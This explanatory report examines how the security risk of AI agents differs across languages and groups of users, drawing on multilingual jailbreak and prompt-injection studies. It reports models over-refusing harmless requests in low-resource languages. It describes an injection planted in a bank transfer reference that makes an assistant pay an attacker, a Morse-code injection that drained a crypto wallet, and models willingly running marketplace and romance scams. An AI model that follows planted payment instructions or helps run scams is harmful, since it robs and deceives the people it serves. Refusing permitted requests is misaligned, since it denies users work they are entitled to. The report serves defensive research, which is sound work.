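# How the security risk of AI agents differs across languages, platforms and groups of people

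## How agents are attacked and why the risk can be uneven

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a browser or a payment service, to carry out tasks for someone. People use agents to sort their inboxes, compare prices and, increasingly, handle money. To do this, an agent has to read text that other people wrote and have some authority over its user's accounts. A stranger may therefore be able to turn the agent against its user by getting it to read text written for that purpose. The risk may be uneven because a person's language, apps, phone and circumstances could each affect how many attacks arrive, how many succeed, who notices them and how much the victim loses.

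The word "agent" has no settled definition, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans and acts, combined with a memory and tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses much the same description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Some tools only fetch information, by searching or reading a file, while others take actions such as sending an email or running a command. Kim, Liu and colleagues' survey of 128 papers finds that letting an agent read arbitrary web pages, reach sensitive data or execute commands makes it more useful but also gives an attacker more to exploit. An injected instruction that does little harm when an agent has narrow permissions can erase files when it has broad ones.

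### From a planted message to stolen money

A hypothetical example from August 2023 still illustrates the mechanism well. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a bank that gives its customers an assistant that can answer questions about their accounts and also move money. An attacker sends one customer a transaction and writes an instruction to the assistant in the reference field, which has no immediate effect.

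Some days later, the customer asks whether she is spending more this month. The assistant fetches her recent transactions, including the one with the attacker's reference, and adds them to the same block of text as the bank's instructions and her question. The model treats the reference as another instruction, so it calls the payment tool and sends her money to the attacker, even though she hasn't clicked on anything or typed anything unwise.

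This is a prompt injection: an outsider plants instructions in text the agent reads, meaning to make it act against its user. The term dates from 2022, and Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind on real applications in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). (Researchers also speak of "direct" injection, where the person typing tries to override the operator's rules. The form that threatens users is the indirect one, and "prompt injection" means only that from here on.)

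Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in a payment reference, which helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an older attack, a hacker types database commands into a web form. Engineers stopped it by making the database treat form entries as data, whatever they contain. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because someone without its privileges can persuade it to use them, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this.

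Tests and incidents have since come close to the 2023 hypothetical. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security firm in which a €0.02 transfer with crafted text in the description field made a large European digital bank's assistant deliver a personalised phishing message. No money moved in the test, and a real thief would still have had to fool the customer. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X in May 2026 that got two linked AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The trade site AMBCrypto cites reports that 80 to 88% of the funds were returned under public pressure, though official statements had not fully confirmed this. Some agents can now access ordinary bank accounts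 too. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, from October 2026, describes customers of large US banks giving their usernames and passwords to personal agents that the banks have not vetted, against the banks' terms.

After an agent obeys a planted instruction, something may still stop the payment before the user loses money. Many systems include a guard, a separate model or classifier that checks messages or planned actions and blocks those it flags as unsafe. The agent may also have to ask its user for approval, although the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through such requests without reading them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, sets a demanding standard for effective oversight, under which the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough information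 to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A user who gets an approval request in a language she reads poorly can refuse it, but may not understand what she is being asked to approve.

### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and finds a wording that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) points out that it is often unclear who the victim is. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attack comes through text planted where the agent will read it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two by authorisation. A jailbreaker is an authenticated user who is entitled to give the agent commands, though not the forbidden one, whereas planted text comes from a source that is not authorised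 to give any.

People often conflate jailbreaks with prompt injections, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, and the two do overlap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by how it works, so one attack can be both. The survey still excludes dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, because a list of harmful requests alone contains no instructions from anyone else to override.

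Criminals can use an agent to scam people who don't use AI themselves, because the agent writes to them directly. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), researchers asked ten commercially hosted models to run a common marketplace fraud, in which a seller offers a free item and collects a delivery fee. Eight of the ten went along with it nearly every time, and the buyer paid in 73% of the conversations in which a model played the seller. Each buyer was simulated by the same model as the seller, so the figure shows how willing the models are to run the scam but is little evidence of how many people would pay. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) tested an autonomous agent on real volunteers, who didn't know what it was. The agent tried to win their emotional trust over WhatsApp, as a scammer does in the long middle stage of a romance scam.

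If a model refuses fewer harmful requests in Zulu than in English, a Zulu speaker's agent might also be easier to hijack, though the jailbreak result alone doesn't show this. Thin safety training in a language might weaken a model's defenses against both kinds of attack. Attackers also combine the two. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found jailbreak-style wording in 43% of the injections they collected from the web.

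But "send $150 to this account" is an ordinary request, so training a model to refuse weapons recipes gives it no reason to refuse the payment. The model has to notice who is asking, and even that may not be enough. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on the same attacked web pages twice, once asking whether the page contained an injection and once giving the model a task to carry out. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page as an attack in the other test. If models can recognise most of the attacks they follow, their refusal rates for harmful questions are a weak guide to whether they will follow planted payment orders.

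The inference is even weaker for scams, where a refusal matters only if it comes from the model the criminal is using. The criminal chooses that model and the language of the instructions. A criminal who is refused in one language can write the prompt in another and ask for output in the victim's language.

### Which languages are low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on, however many people speak it. The usual reference is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by how much raw and labelled text they have. The researchers counted Wikipedia pages to measure raw text, and datasets in two large catalogues to measure labelled text, which is text that people have annotated for some task.

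| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have almost no web text or labelled datasets. Class 3 languages have a strong web presence but too few labelled datasets, and class 5 languages have plenty of both. Classes 0 to 2 are low-resource by any definition and have 2.3 billion speakers in total, while studies differ on whether to count class 3 as low-resource. The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to its class. Amharic, with 22 million speakers by the count Joshi and colleagues use, is in class 2 with Irish. They also compare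 a national language that had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles with one that had 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. The counts are from 2020, and developers have since trained on far more than Wikipedia, so a language's class is only a rough indication of how much text in that language a current model was trained on.

The user's language and the attacker's language can also differ. Chen and colleagues built most of their collection from injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. In 24.4% of cases, the injection shared no language with the surrounding page, usually because an English injection appeared on a page in another language. Hindi appears on 365 of the attacked pages but in only 18 injections, Japanese on 840 pages but in 85 injections, and Bengali on 39 pages but in no injections.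 Some of this gap may be an artefact, because a classifier or a set of 25 text patterns first selected the pages, and those tools could have missed attacks in languages they handle badly. Still, the counts suggest that a Hindi speaker's agent may mostly face attacks in English. If so, a test that translates the attack into Hindi measures a different risk from one that puts only the user's task in Hindi.

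### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their goal. The rate depends heavily on what the testers count as an attempt. Chen and colleagues ran 1,024 tasks against each of seven agents. When they replayed the injections exactly as found on the web, between 0.5% and 4% succeeded. They then let an automated attacker rewrite each failed injection based on the agent's response, up to 64 attempts per task, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The rates rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five.

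Repetition alone accounts for some of a rise like that. An attack with a 2% chance of success on each independent try has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of succeeding at least once in 64 tries, even if the attacker learns nothing between tries. A comparison between languages therefore has to hold the number of attempts fixed, because the success rate per attempt differs from the success rate per target.

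The attacker's goal matters as well. Against Sonnet 5, rewritten injections that needed only a changed answer succeeded 41% of the time, and those that needed the agent to change something in an application, as a theft would, succeeded 8% of the time. For Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, the corresponding figures were 97% and 91%. Even the format of the page makes a difference. In 5,200 runs where 13 models had to summarise a page containing an injection, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed it 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received the HTML, which contains cues that the text is hidden from human readers. (Some of that difference is spurious, because long HTML pages made some models fail outright.)

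### Splitting the loss into four factors

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, defines risk as the likelihood of a hazardous outcome combined with its severity. For comparing groups of people it helps to split the likelihood further:

**expected loss = attempts that reach the group × chance the agent complies × chance nobody catches it × loss per success**

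"Nobody" covers the guard, the user and the bank. The formula holds by definition, without any theory of how attacks work, provided each factor is an average over the cases that got past the previous one. When a criminal approaches the person directly, the second factor becomes the chance that the person complies.

Take two groups, with numbers invented purely to show the arithmetic. All figures are per person per year.

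| | Group A | Group B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Agent complies | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Nobody catches it | 50% | 80% | 1.6 |
| Loss per success | $200 | $150 | 0.75 |
| **Expected loss** | **$40** | **$216** | **5.4** |

Group B loses 5.4 times as much as Group A. B's agents comply more often, which a laboratory test would measure, but that difference accounts for a factor of only 1.5. If a developer closed the compliance gap, B would still lose $144, or 3.6 times A's loss. Published tests give conflicting results on whether agents are easier or harder to hijack outside English, so B's agents might even comply less often than A's. If they complied 1% of the time, half as often as A's, B would still lose $72, compared with A's $40. A test that finds no language gap, or a reversed one, therefore does not establish that two groups are equally safe.

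Comparing losses in dollars also understates the difference when the group with the higher expected loss is poorer. If a household in A earns ten times as much as a household in B, B's expected loss as a share of income is 54 times A's.

Of the four factors, researchers have the best evidence on the chance that the agent complies, because they can measure it in a laboratory with only models and prompts. Device and adoption data help show which model a person uses, and the spread between Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2 suggests that the difference in models could matter a great deal.

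Studies test guards and users separately, so the chance that both miss an attack has to be estimated from two sets of results. Multiplying the two miss rates can understate that chance. If a guard misses 40% of attacks and users miss 50%, together they miss 20% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both fail on the same messages, such as those written in a language the guard handles badly by someone who knows the victim's community, they could together miss as many as 40%.

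The number of attempted attacks is the least-known part of the risk and the most important for comparing groups. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and, with two additional sources, confirmed about 15,400 injections, but they searched for known phrases and acknowledge that they may have missed injections in languages other than English. More than half of the injections were meant to make the model produce garbage, many were placed by website owners to defend their content against AI, and only 13 were meant to extract data. Google ran a similar scan on an archive it describes as the English-speaking web and reported in April 2026 that malicious cases had risen by 32% in three months, though most of the injections it found were pranks and experiments. Neither scan covers private inboxes or chat apps, where a thief can pick a target. The counts from Chen and colleagues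 include other languages, but they can't be converted to rates without the total number of pages the agent read in each language. People who face heightened digital threats because of their work, identity or situation probably face more attempts, and the evidence for this group comes mainly from interviews.

The loss from a successful attack depends partly on who bears it. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023, these banks reimbursed victims 12% of the time when the victim had been tricked into authorising the payment, and 38% of the time when someone else had broken into the account. If reimbursed victims get everything back, a $200 theft costs the average victim $176 in the first case and $124 in the second. A payment that a hijacked agent makes with its user's own password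 does not clearly fit either category, and the bank's decision could change what the victim loses by more than the difference between $200 and $150 in the invented example.

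## Tests of chat models: do refusals weaken in lower-resource languages?

In 2023, a user could often get GPT-4 to answer a harmful question by asking it in Zulu. Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate unsafe English requests into other languages (*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, 2023). They tested 12 languages in low-, mid- and high-resource groups (Slator, *Large Language Model Translation Safety*). Under 1% of requests got past GPT-4's safeguards in English, compared with 79% in the low-resource group (*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, 2026) and under 15% in high-resource languages (*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review).

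The 79% figure is the success rate for an attacker who tries several low-resource languages and needs only one to work. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for Zulu alone at over 50%. This single-language rate is a better guide to what happens when a Zulu speaker makes a single request in Zulu.

Yue Deng and colleagues released *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* in the same month. It introduced MultiJail, a dataset researchers still use, with 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. Without any added instruction, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content. When Deng and colleagues added an instruction meant to make the model break its rules, 81% of attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5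 Turbo and 41% against GPT-4, according to Lucas and colleagues.

### Plain translation now works less often

Many newer models refuse translated requests much more reliably. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025 with MultiJail prompts in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. With only 47 prompts, the test could easily have missed a gap of a few percentage points.

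Marx and Dunaiski contrast their results with the 83% success rate that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili. That figure is so close to the 81% average above that it probably also comes from the tests with the added instruction. If so, the comparison makes the drop in the success rate of translation alone look larger than it is.

Stronger models do better still. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores both in English and on the full set of four languages, although this also means the prompts were too easy to reveal any gap. The other 12 models scored on average 0.03 lower on the full set than in English, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell furthest, from 0.65 to 0.53, while GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models scored slightly higher on the full set. English makes up a quarter of that set, so the average drop in the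 other three languages must be a third larger than these figures, or 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Some small and older models still have large gaps between languages, but the measured size depends heavily on the test. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts translated into Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the same model gave unsafe answers to only 5 to 8 of 75 prompts in each of five languages, including Yoruba, and to none in English, though zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The tests used different prompts and different judge models, and only the 2025 test translated the answers back into English for grading. These differences in method probably explain why the two Yoruba results are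 more than 70 points apart.

A low rate of harmful answers can also mean that the model didn't understand the requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, and recommends that testers always report comprehension alongside refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the requests well and still resisted most attacks in every language tested.

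### A test in 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, covers far more languages than these studies: English and 78 low-resource ones, on ten widely deployed models. Migone takes the prompts that a model answered safely in English and measures what share of them it answers unsafely after translation. This is the bypass rate:

**bypass rate = P(unsafe in the other language, given safe in English)**

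The condition is meant to isolate the effect of translation, because a model that explains how to make a weapon in every language has a safety problem that translation didn't cause. Mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in finding a gap. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier release of the same study. The company took prompts from five existing datasets, translated them with commercial software, checked samples by hand and used an automated grader to mark the answers. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If 25% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, 35% to 39% would be unsafe in the others.

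It is unclear how much of this pattern comes from the languages themselves. Migone finds that the language ordering shared across models is confounded with degenerate translation, where the software's output no longer works as a translation. The languages that look most dangerous may partly be those the software translates worst. However, the models also differ in which languages they fail in, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied. Bad translation alone can't explain them if every model received the same translated prompts, as in the earlier release.

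The study doesn't reliably show which model is safest. Migone computed the bypass rate under three conditioning schemes that all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between schemes even though their responses were the same. In an invented example of how this can happen, two models each get 50 mild prompts and 50 extreme ones. In English, model A answers all 100 safely, and model B answers only the mild ones safely.

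| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompts safe in English | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 5 | 10 |
| Extreme prompts safe in English | 50 | 0 |
| Of these, unsafe after translation | 25 | not counted |
| **Bypass rate on the model's own English-safe prompts** | **30%** | **20%** |
| **Bypass rate on prompts both models answered safely in English** | **10%** | **20%** |

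When each model is tested in other languages only on the prompts it handled safely in English, A looks worse than B, because A's safer behaviour in English leaves it with a harder set of prompts. On the prompts the two models share, A looks twice as good as B.

### A test in which English is often the weakest language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, got a very different result. They ran MultiJail in its ten languages on 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They tested each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all, and ran every prompt ten times per configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses, and two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

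A raw failure rate can't distinguish a weak model from a hard prompt or a badly translated one. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same answer sheets. Here models take the place of pupils, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

**P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )**

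| Symbol | Differs by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | the model's general robustness |
| δ | model and language | how much more or less robust the model is in this language than in English |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | language | how much harder the language makes all prompts |
| τ | prompt and language | how much harder this prompt is in this language than the other terms predict |
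| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones |

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero for English. Suppose α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2, γ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5 in another language, the chance falls to σ(0.4), or 60%. Most of the fall is due to τ, the extra trouble this particular prompt causes in that language.

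The responses alone do not determine all of these values. Raising a language's γ and every model's δ in that language by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so telling a hard language apart from models that are weak in it depends partly on assumptions in the fit. There is a similar problem with γ and τ, which Zhang and colleagues handle by anchoring the scale on 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages.

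The main finding appears in the raw failure rates, so it doesn't depend on any of this. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. If each model is counted once, English was worst for six of the 16 models, including four versions of Grok. Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models often showed the more familiar pattern of failing most in Swahili or Javanese.

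The researchers repeated the test on XSafety, a different set of prompts, and English was again the worst language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than before, so which models are weakest in English seems to depend on the prompts.

Grok might have looked safer in Bengali only because it didn't understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues used another model to check for this and found signs of it in 2.2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages. After they removed these responses and those the provider had blocked, Grok's failure rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. The check caught off-topic answers and statements that the model couldn't read the language. But it counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine, so it would have missed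 cases where a model only half understood a prompt and refused as a precaution.

Mistranslation explains little of the overall pattern. Translation quality accounted for about 1% of the variation in τ, even though native speakers who checked 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts found noticeable problems in 11% of them. But a few bad translations mattered a lot. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car, and the models' answers to it counted as unsafe 57% of the time, though some of them were probably answering a harmless question.

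### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues count every prompt, whereas Migone counts only prompts that the model handled safely in English. English therefore has a failure rate of zero in Migone's data by construction, and no other language can have a lower rate. Migone would exclude, for example, a prompt that the model answered unsafely in English but refused in Bengali.

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 prompts unsafely in English. When the same prompts are in Bengali, it answers 14 of the other 70 unsafely but refuses 20 of the original 30. The bypass rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%, but the total number of unsafe answers falls from 30 to 24, so the model is safer in Bengali.

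Random variation also raises the bypass rate. If a model has a 20% chance of answering any prompt unsafely in any language, testers who try each prompt once per language will record a bypass rate of 20% even though there is no language gap. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by running each prompt ten times. They also found that responses to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages, which would make single tries especially unreliable there.

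The bypass rate shows whether translating a request helps an attacker whom a model has refused in English. Finding out whether Bengali speakers get less protection than English speakers requires comparing the overall rates for the two languages.

Conditioning can't fully explain the disagreement, because Welo Data's earlier release also compared overall rates, and most models gave unsafe answers more often in low-resource languages, by 6 to 25 percentage points. The choice of languages and models probably explains much of the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested only three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), so their results are weak evidence about the dozens of less-resourced languages in Migone's test. Grok accounts for about a quarter of the configurations in Zhang's test and most of the reversal. The translations also differ, since Welo Data used software and MultiJail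 used human translators. Computing both measures on the same responses would show how much of the disagreement comes from conditioning.

### Attackers who persist or persuade

A real attacker can keep trying after a refusal. Marx and Dunaiski also tested 55 conversations in which the user works toward a harmful answer over several messages. They used Google Translate to translate these into four African languages. Native speakers then took over the same conversations, improving the wording and adapting to the model's replies.

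| Language | Automated | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

These attacks worked far better than single translated prompts, and in the automated test they worked best in English. But the conversations came from jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English. This selection favours English, just as Migone's counts against the other languages. Models also gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

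Marx and Dunaiski's English results cast doubt on their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. They base it on the rise in success rates when native speakers took over, but the rate rose by 15 points in English, where there was nothing to translate, and by only 12 to 13 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa. People's ability to adapt to the model's replies could explain all of these increases. The native speakers also worked with only three of the seven models, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

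A model's fluency seems to help the attacker in Indian languages too. For *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) rewrote 300 harmful questions using six persuasion techniques, such as citing an authority, and translated them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. They tested five open-weight models on the resulting 7,200 prompts. No language was consistently the weakest: Gemma3-4B failed most in Bengali, at 81.7%, Qwen3-8B in Marathi, at 78.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B in Hindi, at 71.6%. Llama-3-Nanda-10B, which was trained mainly on Hindi and English, showed the clearest contrast, failing 68.3% of the time in Hindi, 26.2% in Bengali and 23.2% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues suggest that low rates may reflect short or incoherent answers rather than better safety training. Making a model more fluent in Punjabi could therefore make it more dangerous in that language, unless its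 developers also improve its safety training.

### What causes the gap

A shortage of training text is the most obvious explanation, but it can weaken a model's ability to give a useful harmful answer as well as its refusals. Yong and colleagues attribute their result to "mismatched generalization", meaning that GPT-4's abilities extended to low-resource languages but its safety training did not. If so, the risk should be highest in languages that a model knows well enough to answer in but not well enough to refuse in. The evidence fits this loosely. After adjusting for each model's robustness, Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. But the share didn't rise steadily as resources fell.

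The evidence for a lack of safety training outside English is more direct. Developers often train a model to refuse by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. Lucas and colleagues report that in low-resource languages, reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time. That is no better than chance, so training on their scores can't teach a model much about when to refuse.

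Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model when refusals weaken. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that the internal signal that triggers a refusal works across languages. According to the summary of that paper in *Minionese* (2026), jailbreaks persist because models don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones clearly enough outside English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the model does represent the harm but fails to act on it. If so, developers may be able to fix the refusal step without first improving the model's grasp of the language.

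Mistranslation matters more for individual prompts than for averages, and it can make the measured gap too small or too large. A garbled prompt may get a useless answer that counts as safe, while a prompt that has lost its harmful meaning may get a helpful answer that counts as unsafe. Mistranslation can also distort which topics look risky. In Zhang and colleagues' results, theft has the largest language-specific gaps of any common category, but the hot-wiring question alone accounts for seven of the 15 most extreme cases.

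Some ideas also don't carry over between cultures. Native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 prompts that had perfect translations and extreme values of τ. Several of the 12 referred to American institutions such as the FBI. Because the sample was small, Zhang and colleagues treat this mismatch only as a plausible contributor. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with culturally adapted prompts in African languages, using small open models. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the adapted ones. Refusals of the literal prompts were already so rare that adaptation could hardly have reduced them further, so the similar rates don't show that culture is irrelevant.

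### Needless refusals

Models may also refuse harmless requests more often in low-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues argue that speakers of these languages face a "dual curse" of more harmful content and more false refusals. They base the claim about refusals partly on the "relevance curse" that Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Language Barrier*. But that term refers to models giving less relevant answers to malicious prompts because they follow instructions less well, which is different from refusing harmless requests.

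Better evidence comes from *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), which tested two models on 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, in English and 11 other languages. Refusals of unsafe prompts weakened in only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 97.5% of them in English but 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The other model refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

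Models also refuse harmless requests in English. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Apertus refused 20.8% of such requests, and safety training in many languages cut this to 6.2%.

The finding that some models are safest outside English is hard to interpret because models may also refuse harmless requests. Grok's lower failure rate in Bengali could mean that it recognises harm better in that language, or that it refuses more of everything. MultiJail can't distinguish these explanations because all its prompts are meant to be harmful. Testing Grok on a matched set of harmless prompts in the same languages would show whether it also refuses more of those in Bengali, which would make it less useful to Bengali speakers.

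## Tests of agents in several languages

A chat model does harm by writing a harmful answer, but an agent carrying out a harmful task must also pick the right tool, fill in the right values and often complete several steps in order. Poor command of a language can weaken an agent's safeguards, but it can also hinder an attack at more points than in a chat.

Three large studies have compared agents across languages, with different results. One found agents much easier to attack in languages other than English, another found small differences in both directions, and a joint test by several governments found no consistent pattern.

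### A test with a large gap

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gap. The researchers, from Fujitsu and the AI company Cohere, translated four English benchmarks for agents into 11 languages, producing 805 tasks in each of 12 languages, including English. Of these, 400 come from Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents in roles such as travel agent or system administrator break their rules under attack. The attacks include prompt injections, planted memories and misuse of tools, and the researchers report a single success rate for all of them. The other 405 tasks measure ordinary ability at research, mathematics and software repair.

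When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, attacks succeeded 32.7% of the time in English and 47.3% on average in the other languages. The researchers also tested Qwen2 7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Language | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini, input first translated to English | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7% | – | 48.2% |
| Spanish | 39.2% | 35.7% | 57.6% |
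| Italian | 39.2% | 35.5% | 59.2% |
| Russian | 39.5% | 37.2% | 61.5% |
| German | 40.0% | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Hebrew | 40.5% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| Arabic | 42.5% | 42.5% | 51.6% |
| Korean | 53.0% | 44.2% | 57.0% |
| Hindi | 55.0% | 48.0% | 63.3% |
| Japanese | 56.0% | 49.0% | 48.9% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 57.0% | 30.5% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 58.7% | 35.5% | 44.7% |
| **Mean outside English** | **47.3%** | **40.4%** | **57.2%** |

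A shortage of training text doesn't explain this ordering. None of the 12 languages is very low-resource, and Hofman and colleagues name Amharic and Uyghur as examples of such languages missing from the test. Hebrew, which has the least text of the 12 according to Joshi and colleagues' classes, is among the safer languages for GPT-5 mini, while Japanese, in the best-supplied class, is among the worst. Portuguese is 18 points above Spanish, even though the two are closely related and both have a lot of text online.

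The ranking of languages also changes with the model. Chinese is the weakest language for GPT-5 mini and the strongest for Qwen2 7B, where it beats English. German is one of the safer languages for GPT-5 mini but the weakest for Qwen2 7B. Hofman and colleagues plausibly attribute Qwen's good results in Chinese and Japanese to its strong training in those languages. If they are right, a Chinese speaker's risk depends a lot on which developer's model her agent uses.

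To find out how much of the gap comes from the language itself, the researchers translated every non-English input into English before giving it to GPT-5 mini. Translation cut the gap from 14.6 points to 7.7. Two thirds of the improvement came from Portuguese and Chinese. In the other nine languages, attack success fell by about 3 points on average, and in Hebrew it rose by 7.5.

The round trip through another language may have changed the wording in ways that happened to help the attacks, or some of the remaining gap may be chance. Both explanations are more likely than the one Hofman and colleagues give, that agents have deeper limits in reasoning across languages, because an agent that receives only English input doesn't have to reason across languages. Native speakers judged 97% of the security prompts they checked to be usable, which suggests that the translations were good overall.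 But the published scores cover ten languages and leave out Chinese, the language with the highest attack success rate.

The paper is also unclear about whether the attacks were translated. Hofman and colleagues say in the main text that they "preserved exactly" the adversarial prompts in the security benchmark, and in an appendix that they translated only the task inputs and expected outputs. That would mean that an agent working on a Hindi task, for example, faced an attack in English. But elsewhere they say that direct translations of English jailbreak prompts were enough to make agents break their rules. They also told the people checking the translations that the security samples probed manipulative instructions, which suggests that the attacks were translated too.

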